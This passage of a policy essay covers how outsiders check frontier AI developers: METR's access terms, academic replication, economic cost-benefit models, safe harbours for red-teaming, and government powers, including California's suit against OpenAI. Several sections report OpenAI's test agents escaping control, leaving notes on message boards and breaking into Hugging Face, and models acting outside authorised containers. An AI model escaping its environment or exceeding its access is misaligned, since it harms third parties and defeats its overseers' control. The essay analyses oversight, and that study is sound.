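Critics think an evaluator that depends on invitations can't be a serious check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that accounting rules would probably disqualify an auditor with such close connections. Comparing METR to a bank supervisor is also misleading, because METR works under a contract and lacks a supervisor's legal authority.

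METR's finances are less of a concern. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But developers give it free access and computing credits that it would struggle to replace. Donors can pay METR's salaries but can't get it into Anthropic's building. This is why a reader commented under the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

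The argument for accepting these terms is that nobody else was offering better ones. If METR had refused to work under a veto in March, the public would not have learned about the employee who never answered the question. In that review, METR wrote that it wanted to replace general vetoes with a right to redact, and by October Anthropic had agreed to this. METR also had more editorial independence in the Frontier Risk Report than in its earlier work with companies. An outside evaluator that had demanded full independence all year might have had a cleaner reputation but no access to the evidence.

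Both sides are partly right. METR's own account clearly shows that goodwill softened its criticism slightly, since it didn't contest some redactions and left out some comparisons. Yet it told the public that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. That is a better record than you would expect from Gyges's argument.

METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed with its main conclusion both times, that the risk from automated research was very low in February and low in August. That has been easy for Anthropic to tolerate. The harder test will come when an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees, with billions of dollars at stake.

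## What academics and economists add to risk assessment

METR's six people at Anthropic can read messages that no professor will ever see, but they can't also be experts in virology, water engineering and the value of a human life. Most people with that expertise work elsewhere, many at universities, and have only what developers publish and what they can learn by using the models on sale. Academics can use this evidence to assess whether a model is as safe as its developer believes, and economists can use it to estimate how much a society should give up to make the model safer.

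### What academics do with the evidence

A university laboratory that buys access to the guarded Kestrel can try to replicate the developer's result of 8 working attacks. If it gets 40, either the safeguards are weaker than the developer believed or the laboratory was better at drawing out the model's ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions reported cases in which outsiders built better tools around a model and got more hacking skill out of it than pre-release tests had shown. But if the developer published only a score, the laboratory has to guess how the developer ran the test, and a wrong guess could also explain the difference.

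Academics also know things about the world that AI companies may not. A water engineer could judge whether Kestrel's two attacks on treatment plants would cut off a city's supply or only set off an alarm that staff reset by hand. In biology, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. How much this helps a would-be attacker depends on where novices fail, and some experts think most novices would still be unable to get the equipment and regulated materials or carry out the complex procedures.

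### Pooling the evidence

A single study rarely settles such a question, so academics also combine studies. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised them. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the report, but the writers had full control over the content. They made no policy recommendations. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the panel's preliminary report of July 1, 2026.

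The chapter on biological weapons shows the value of pooling evidence. Models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but these tests don't measure whether a model helps people do the work. Researchers measure that with uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. The early studies found small effects or none, mostly too small to distinguish from chance. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks. Someone who read only the early studies would be more reassured than someone who had also read the later one. Bengio and colleagues point out that the early studies had small and possibly unrepresentative groups and tested models that quickly became outdated, and they conclude that the real effect is still very uncertain.

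The later result came from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't reproduce it without access to the version of the model without safeguards, so readers have to trust Anthropic for the most worrying evidence in this chapter. Academics can do much more with tools that anyone can download. Researchers surveyed 375 AI tools for biology without needing any company's permission, and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

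Bengio and colleagues identify company data they lacked. Developers know what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but much of this remains undisclosed. They usually share limited information about training data, though more would help outsiders judge how a model acquired a dangerous skill. They report their biological tests in varying detail and withhold some results entirely. Public reports of attackers using AI rarely show whether AI caused a rise in attacks, since better detection could also increase the number recorded. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable.

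An annual synthesis of the evidence is also too slow to give timely warning. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and its writers knew of no AI system that had carried out a real cyberattack from start to finish. That statement was reasonable when they wrote it, but five months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why outside tests are hard to run

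Academics can't test a company's internal models without an invitation. Universities also can't afford to train a comparable model to see which training choices make it dangerous, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Even testing is expensive, since the $400,000 worth of access that METR used in its Hugging Face investigation would use up the entire budget of many university grants.

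Academics who can afford to test a public model may break its terms of service by doing so. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI prohibited national security or intelligence work without its approval, and the researchers could find no direct way to request it. A professor with a defence ministry grant might therefore be unable to use the company's models. The terms would also prohibit research on how easily users can get past safeguards, which is what the public needs to know about the guarded Kestrel.

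Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven developers, none of which offered researchers comprehensive protection. Companies' policies didn't let researchers break the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security, and some companies suspended people who reported flaws. In 2023, many of these developers had promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. It isn't clear how much research the policies prevent. Davidson and colleagues worked from the policies' wording and acknowledge that they would need to interview researchers to confirm its effects.

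Companies can remove some of these obstacles by paying for research or hiring the researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has co-funded a new uplift study of novices. Such studies are rare, expensive and legally awkward, so this one might not have happened without the industry's money. But whoever pays can influence which model the researchers test and what they ask.

A virologist who joins a developer gains access to the model without its safeguards but usually gives up the freedom to publish what it can do. Miles Brundage, who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at OpenAI until October 2024 and, when he left, mentioned difficulty speaking freely, according to DigiconAsia. He now proposes stricter external audits. People who have worked inside a company know where to look for risks, but it is odd that they have to resign before they can tell anyone.

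### Protection for researchers who find flaws

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies protect people who test their models in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The technical safe harbour matters because a company can end a research project by closing an account, without going to court. The paper's most important condition is that companies shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had at the time. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Davidson and colleagues similarly suggest adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to every company's terms, with ethical oversight of sensitive work.

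Ordinary security research already has some of this protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice stopped seeking charges under the main federal hacking law against people who test software in good faith. A lawyer at HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). A researcher who gets Kestrel to write dangerous instructions hasn't broken into anything, so it is unclear which rules apply. Copyright law leaves a similar gap. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US ruling made clear that some common ways of testing AI are lawful but gave no formal exemption for research into whether models are trustworthy.

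Since then, companies have voluntarily adopted parts of the idea. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research. Participating companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing and to support researchers if someone else does. In its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

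In March, OpenAI (2026) began a public programme that pays for reports of safety problems, such as a way to hijack someone else's AI agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its safeguards. To test the safeguards against biological weapons, researchers must apply to a separate programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. This secrecy is justified, because publishing a way to defeat those safeguards could help someone build such a weapon. But the arrangement also lets OpenAI choose who tests its models on the most dangerous subject and restrict what they can tell the public.

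The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) would have NIST create a national database of AI flaws. A flaw wouldn't need to involve harm or bad intent, so OpenAI, for example, could have reported the message boards it found in May 2026, which probably fell outside SB 53. The committee approved the bill with no votes against. But reporting would be voluntary, and the bill offers no legal protection to the people who find flaws. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which also aims to improve the tracking of AI incidents.

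### From a probability to a budget

Even if academics could establish that a model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, someone would still have to decide what to do about it. Economists approach this by comparing the cost of reducing a risk with the value of the harm avoided. US agencies routinely value an average American life at about $10 million, a figure that comes from how much people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their own risk of death. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies it to AI. For Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the first step is short:

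1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). If the danger arrives within 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5% of national income every year, provided the money eliminated the whole risk.

It probably wouldn't, so Jones builds a model in which spending brings diminishing returns. Let S be the share of income that a country spends on safety each year, p the risk if it spends nothing, and f the fraction of that risk that money could remove. V is the discounted value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and a describes how effective the spending is. The best S satisfies

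e^(aS) = a · f · p · V · (1 − S)²

The left side grows because each extra dollar removes less risk than the last. The right side shrinks because people feel each further sacrifice more. If the right side is below 1 when S is zero, even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years, money could remove half of it, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of that half. This makes a about 6.9 and V about 122, and the best S is 15.8%. The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

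| Assumption changed | Best share of national income each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0% |
| A year's income removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's income removes 10% of the avoidable risk | 0% |
| People discount the future by 5% a year, not 1% | 11.4% |
| Future people, as many as are alive today, count too | 29.5% |

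Jones doesn't vary the discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. The table's figure comes from changing only the discount over the ten years before the disaster and solving the same equation. The effect is modest over ten years but would be much larger over a century. At 1% a year, a life saved in 100 years counts for 37% of a life saved now, and at 5% it counts for 0.6%. Disagreements about discounting matter most to people who want to include distant generations.

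The weakest input in Jones's model is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody knows how much risk another billion dollars of safety work would remove. Jones therefore runs the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of national income, but it is zero in a third of the runs. Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, called the paper "admirably bold" and stressed the huge uncertainty about its parameters.

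Developers could reduce some of that uncertainty. Kestrel's safeguards cut its working attacks from 60 to 8, and the developer knows what they cost to build. With figures like these from several companies and the number of real attempts at misuse, an economist could at least estimate how much safeguards reduce misuse for the money spent. The economist can't put a risk described only as "low" into the equation.

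Cost-benefit analysis doesn't always favour caution. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI also helped people live much longer. But Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without controversial assumptions about the far future. They prefer it to arguments based on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because those arguments would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government couldn't impose.

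### When the worst case takes over

The economist Martin Weitzman identified a deeper difficulty in a 2009 paper on climate change. Suppose that a disaster costing $1 billion has a 10% chance of happening, and that each disaster ten times as costly is half as likely. The first adds $100 million to the expected loss, the $10 billion disaster adds $500 million, the $100 billion one $2.5 billion and the $1 trillion one $12.5 billion. Each disaster adds five times as much as the one before, so the total depends mostly on the worst outcome included in the estimate. If each disaster were instead one-twentieth as likely as the one before, each would add half as much, and the total would never pass $200 million.

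To choose between these two sums, an economist must know how quickly the probability of disaster falls as disasters get worse, and there is almost no data on disasters that large. Weitzman showed that, under some assumptions about this uncertainty and people's fear of ruin, society should be willing to pay an unlimited amount to avoid the most extreme disasters. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under rather special conditions. An economist can also keep the sum finite by capping the worst loss, as Jones does in effect by giving each life a finite value and, in the baseline, leaving out future generations. But the cap helps determine the answer, and choosing it is partly an ethical judgement.

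In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled how fast society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, but industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it. Waiting is therefore valuable because it keeps the choice open until people know more. The best path in the model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs. If the damage would grow with the technology's power, faster improvement can call for slower adoption, because more is at stake if the technology goes wrong.

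Companies in the model move too fast when they don't bear all the harm they cause. Jones likewise expects AI companies to get the balance wrong without intervention, because so much of the harm would fall on others. The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. If a developer hides its near misses, everyone else puts up with the delay but learns little from it, so economists have their own reason to want the evidence that Cotra asks developers to publish.

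### Whose probability?

All these calculations depend on a probability, and informed people disagree about it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the averages were above 10%. The effect of the wording on the median suggests that many respondents had no firm figure in mind.

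In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money for persuading each other, but the two groups' forecasts ended almost as far apart as they began.

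The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' extinction estimates matters for policy. If both estimates are applied to the next ten years, which exaggerates them, Jones's equation justifies spending about 27% of national income a year with the experts' figure and about 5% with the superforecasters'. If spending a year's income would remove only 20% of the avoidable risk, the experts' figure justifies about 30% and the superforecasters' justifies nothing.

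There is less good evidence about the views of people who work at the laboratories. In 2021 the researcher Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, but only 44 replied. The median respondent saw a 30% chance that AI systems which didn't do what their makers intended would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future. This outcome includes more than extinction. People who expect such a disaster are also more likely to take jobs trying to prevent it.

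Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Experts know more about the technology but may overrate the importance of their own subject. The tournament's participants had little access to what developers knew about their strongest models, and more evidence might have narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. But months of argument barely narrowed it, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about how to reason from evidence that everyone already has.

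### Economists on the payroll

Some economists get data they would otherwise lack by working for a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic can study how people use their models, which outside economists can do only with the companies' permission. A council of outside economists has also advised Anthropic since 2025. Working with a developer can let economists do research that nobody else could do, but the company decides what to release.

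Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes their account and OpenAI's reply that it had only expanded the team's scope. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in an internal memo that a company with such a leading role in deploying AI should develop solutions as well as identify problems.

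Kwon's argument has some merit, but a company can work on solutions and still publish its findings about the problems. The sources were anonymous, and no public list shows which studies OpenAI turned down. The team's place in the company is a better reason for concern. The team had belonged to the AGI Readiness group, which OpenAI disbanded in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). By the time of the dispute, the team's head reported to Chris Lehane, who directs OpenAI's lobbying. Even honest economists might choose safer topics if their manager reports to someone who has to promote the company's position to Congress.

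The dispute was about jobs and the wider economy, not catastrophic risk, but a study that estimated large economic losses from a catastrophe would be at least as unwelcome. Companies could make selective publication easier to detect by publicly registering each study before they know the results, as medical researchers do with drug trials, so that readers could see which studies were never published.

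### Putting a price on Kestrel

Suppose Kestrel's developer could spend three months strengthening the safeguards, and the delay would cost the company and its customers $200 million. An economist considers one possible disaster, an attack on a water system that kills 1,000 people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 billion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than two percentage points, because 2% of $10 billion is $200 million.

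This narrows the argument without settling it. Anyone who wants to release Kestrel without the delay has to claim that the delay would reduce the risk by less than two points, that it would cost more than $200 million, or that the lives are worth less than $10 million each. Water engineers and security researchers could test the first claim if they had the unguarded model and the two attacks. But even if they convinced everyone that the reduction was five points, neither they nor the economist could make the developer wait. It might not choose to, because it would lose the sales while other people would suffer the deaths.

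## What governments can find out and compel

METR can tell readers that a company's evidence is weak, and an economist can show that a delay would do more good than harm, but neither can force a developer to hand over its files or delay a release, as a public authority sometimes can. Suppose a California official reads the summary that Kestrel's developer sent to the state and wants to know who has been using the version without safeguards. With the right legal powers, the official could demand the access logs, question an engineer under oath, or keep Kestrel off the market until the developer gave adequate answers.

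Different authorities hold these powers, and some powers belong to nobody who specialises in AI:

| Power | Task of oversight | Who has it over AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding records | Finding out, checking | California's attorney general, committees of Congress, the EU's AI Office |
| Taking sworn testimony | Finding out, checking | California's attorney general, committees of Congress |
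| Testing a model before release | Checking | US and UK government institutes, if the developer agrees |
| Inspecting premises | Finding out, checking | In the US, mainly police with a search warrant |
| Ordering changes | Compelling | The European Commission; a court in California |
| Imposing penalties | Compelling | The European Commission; a court in California |
| Stopping deployment | Deciding, compelling | The European Commission, within the EU; possibly a court in California |

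An official who demands records can ask questions that the developer chose not to address in its system card. Testimony can also reveal things that nobody wrote down. Apollo Research may have to leave an OpenAI engineer's unconfirmed remark out of its report, but a state lawyer could question the same engineer under oath, when lying would be a crime.

### Testing by consent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the federal government. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. ABC News reported in September that CAISI already evaluates some of the largest companies' models, but developers submit them voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test major models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers'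 cooperation to access unreleased models.

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024 and o1 before OpenAI released it that December, and they published reports on both. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most of the American institute's tests of them. This finding was useful, but it came out after the release, and neither institute could have delayed the model because of it. CAISI doesn't need permission to test models that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

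For a little over a year, the US government could also compel companies to disclose some information about their AI models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to disclose current and planned training, how they were protecting the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* treats the revocation as a sign of the administration's lighter approach to regulation.

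The federal government therefore lost its ongoing right to be told about a dangerous model while the developer was still building it. The order had not let officials block a release, and its reporting requirement might not have covered agents leaving notes on a message board. But it would have given officials a reason to talk regularly with the people running OpenAI's tests. California's confidential summaries replace part of this reporting, but only for one state.

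The US government returned to the subject in 2026 because of models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release had shown how much depended on one company's judgement. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that set up classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a period for government review of models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Agencies had until August 1 to work out the details, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

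Developers don't have to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, Trump had been due to sign a more ambitious draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. The analysis considers the 30-day voluntary review a workable start.

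Under this system, federal testers have much the same problem as METR, because a developer can decline the test. But the NSA knows about attacks that no private evaluator has seen, and developers can't train a model on the answers to a classified benchmark. The public can't check a classified result, though, so readers have to trust the agency instead of the developer.

### The EU's stronger powers

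Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had much stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code for the evaluation. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it.

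A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

These powers cover most of what the official in Sacramento might want, though the Act doesn't require a government test before a model is released. The rules also mainly cover models that companies place on the European market. Kestrel is on sale there, so the AI Office could ask about the version without safeguards. It would have a weaker claim to information about a successor that only the engineers in California had used. The Commission has held these powers for four months, which is too short to know how firmly it will use them.

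### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, which is much broader than the 18 days METR had agreed to study.

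In response to the subpoena, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The number is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", since a harmless note on a message board and a break-in could each count as one. It still suggests a pattern, and OpenAI had kept the question of whether there was one out of METR's investigation.

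The state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide much else. It describes the company's responses as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the subpoena gave the state one number and little else that wasn't already public. An official can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time, and a company with good lawyers can dispute every category of document.

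Bonta sued on November 16, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) confirms. The complaint relies on two older, general laws: California's ban on unfair business practices and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against things that endanger a whole community. California cities and counties had used nuisance law against makers of lead paint. The complaint's title page doesn't name SB 53, which makes sense because the state's emergency office had decided the attack fell below that law's reporting threshold.

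The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's published assurances have therefore become evidence against it. Here disclosure helps an authority that can compel change, although other companies could also learn from the case to promise less. The California Department of Justice objects in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from "unsafe experiments".

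The state wants penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI remove the danger. A court will have to decide whether the state's allegations are true. The lawsuit could also give the state information that its subpoena didn't, because both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But Bonta sued four months after the attack and six months after agents left their first note, so even a complete victory would come too late to prevent either.

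### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress began asking questions earlier and had less success. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for logs and other details of their security incidents. Both companies replied with some information but no logs, and Casar called the replies "insufficient".

Anthropic didn't address a question about how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) gives both companies until September 15 to improve their answers. California later got a number from OpenAI in answer to a similar question. The companies and the wording were different, but so was the legal force behind the questions. A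 letter from individual members of Congress is only a request. A committee can vote to issue a subpoena or authorise its chair to issue one, but Casar's party was in the minority and lacked the votes to do this on its own.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was better placed because he leads a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. He launched an investigation in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess its models. In response to both, OpenAI said it had already investigated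 extensively and published a detailed report, as quoted in ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

OpenAI's answer shows how a voluntary report can hinder oversight. The August report was unusually frank, and it allowed the company to tell two senators that the work was done, even though the report left out the German wiki. Van Hollen was asking for a way for federal experts to look for themselves, which no report could provide.

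### Proposals for stronger powers

By late 2026, some of the companies were asking for compulsory checks. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also recommends that legislatures create further powers in advance, starting with demands for more information and testing and going as far as limiting a developer's access to computing power.

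Other proposals would give the final decision to different people:

| Proposal | What would happen | Who would decide what is too dangerous | What would make developers comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Government tests before release, and stricter limits as AI does more of its own research | Governments | Law |
| Three state lawmakers | Developers negotiate a shared pace, and third parties verify it | The developers, together | Their agreement |
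| Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | A ban on superintelligent AI, and a pause in advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules | Congress, then the regulator | Law |

Testing before release would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model. It would also come too late for the unguarded Kestrel, which the engineers were already using. Microsoft's proposed limits on autonomous AI research and its call for compulsory incident reports would address the problem more directly. Microsoft sells computing power and develops its own models, so it would be subject to some of these rules and might profit from others.

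Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' AI safety laws, proposed the safety pact among AI companies. They want it because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but they say it would not be "a replacement" for government action (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Developers could join or leave the pact quickly. It might address the problem Anthropic cited for dropping its promise to pause, since each company would slow down only if its rivals did. But the people who live near a water plant would have no part in the negotiation.

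Sanders and Casar's bill would have Congress make the first decision, without waiting for a developer's test results. It would stop careful and careless developers alike, and the regulator would have to work out which systems count as superintelligent or advanced. The bill hasn't become law, and Congress has repeatedly failed to pass much narrower technology bills.

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US energy official, is more sceptical. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), he writes that safety tests before release are unlikely to work because models have too many possible uses and change too fast. But he sees merit in examiners like those who supervise banks. Developers would have to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and a government body could read them in confidence and require fixes before a problem became a crisis. Such an examiner might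 have asked OpenAI about the message board in May. METR's people at Anthropic do similar work, but they can't order fixes.

### Objections to giving officials more power

Officials may not understand what they are inspecting. Developers can pay experts far more than governments can, and an examiner who can't elicit a model's full ability will pass dangerous models. Governments can hire capable testers, as the American and British institutes have done, and a legal right of access would let them bring in specialists from universities. Microsoft suggests that governments build on methods the industry already uses while keeping authority over the requirements. This would save time, but regulators who learn everything from the companies may come to see risk as the companies do, which is a form of regulatory capture.

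The companies are trying to influence the rules. OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed the June order. Sam Altman met congressional leaders that same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, people including former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the companies seemed to be setting the terms for their own safety rules. Banning companies from the discussion would be foolish, because they know things that legislators need to hear. It would help to limit moves between a regulator and the companies it examines, and to publish the reasons for each decision so that outside scientists can criticise them.

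An agency that holds the records of several developers would also be an attractive target for spies. Examiners can reduce that risk by reading records and testing models on the developer's computers, as METR's staff do, without keeping copies. Misuse by the government is harder to guard against. Kestrel's attacks on water plants would interest an agency that plans such attacks on other countries. The people who examine the model for safety therefore shouldn't also be its potential customers.

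OpenAI's requests to California raise the worry that strict rules protect large companies from competition. In August it asked the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. It has said its own new safeguards cause "great cost and delays". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says that such costs could become a "moat" around established developers, though the protections may still be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Governor Newsom that young companies often couldn't absorb compliance costs.

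The risk that regulation will protect large developers from smaller competitors depends mostly on which companies the law covers. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with ten employees doesn't face them. If the government does the testing at public expense, companies also avoid one of the bigger costs. But if a small company trains a model that can attack water plants, its size isn't a good reason to exempt it.

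Politics can lead a government to understate or overstate the danger. Trump dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX" in September, and one adviser's concerns were reportedly enough to stop the draft order in May. Bonta holds elected office and may gain from suing an unpopular company. An agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would be somewhat better protected from political pressure, and courts can overturn a decision that no evidence supports. Published risk reports also help, because they let outsiders see when an official has ignored the evidence.

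Koonin mainly objects that developers can escape supervision. A bank must accept its supervisors because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A developer that disliked its examiners could move abroad or release its model for anyone to download, and no American official could inspect a rival in China. Koonin argues that AI, unlike a nuclear programme, leaves nothing for foreign inspectors to detect, and that anyone with "a credit card and a cloud account" can develop it.

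That is true of small models but much less so of frontier models. Training one costs far more than a credit card would cover and requires huge data centres, which are hard to move or hide. Developers also need customers, and the EU applies its rules to any company that sells there, wherever it is based. Rules on sales wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally in another country, so Koonin is right that national oversight leaves a gap. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own systems, and better oversight of American companies could have made that less likely whatever China did.

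### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Suppose an examiner has seen everything and nobody disputes the facts. Releasing Kestrel now would help software makers find flaws three months sooner, which would prevent attacks on hospitals that would have killed 30 people. It would also add a 2% chance of an attack on a water system that would kill 1,000 people, or 20 expected deaths. Releasing it now would therefore save ten lives on average.

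A town that drinks from that water system could still reasonably object. It never agreed to the risk, gets few of the benefits, and might think that losing 1,000 people at once is worse than losing the same number in scattered accidents. A hospital patient could just as reasonably object to waiting. The town and the patient already agree about what will happen but disagree about how to share the danger among people who have different things to lose, so more testing can't settle the dispute.

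The same model might help one person poison a town's water and help a doctor treat a patient. The developer is badly placed to weigh the town's safety against the patient's treatment, since it earns money from an early release. METR has no financial stake, but nobody elected it. A legislature at least has to listen to both the town and the patient, and voters can remove its members. It may still choose badly, and people in other countries could drink poisoned water without having had a vote. The legislature could also set a standard and ask an agency to apply it, as legislatures do for pesticides, so that politicians don't have to judge each model.

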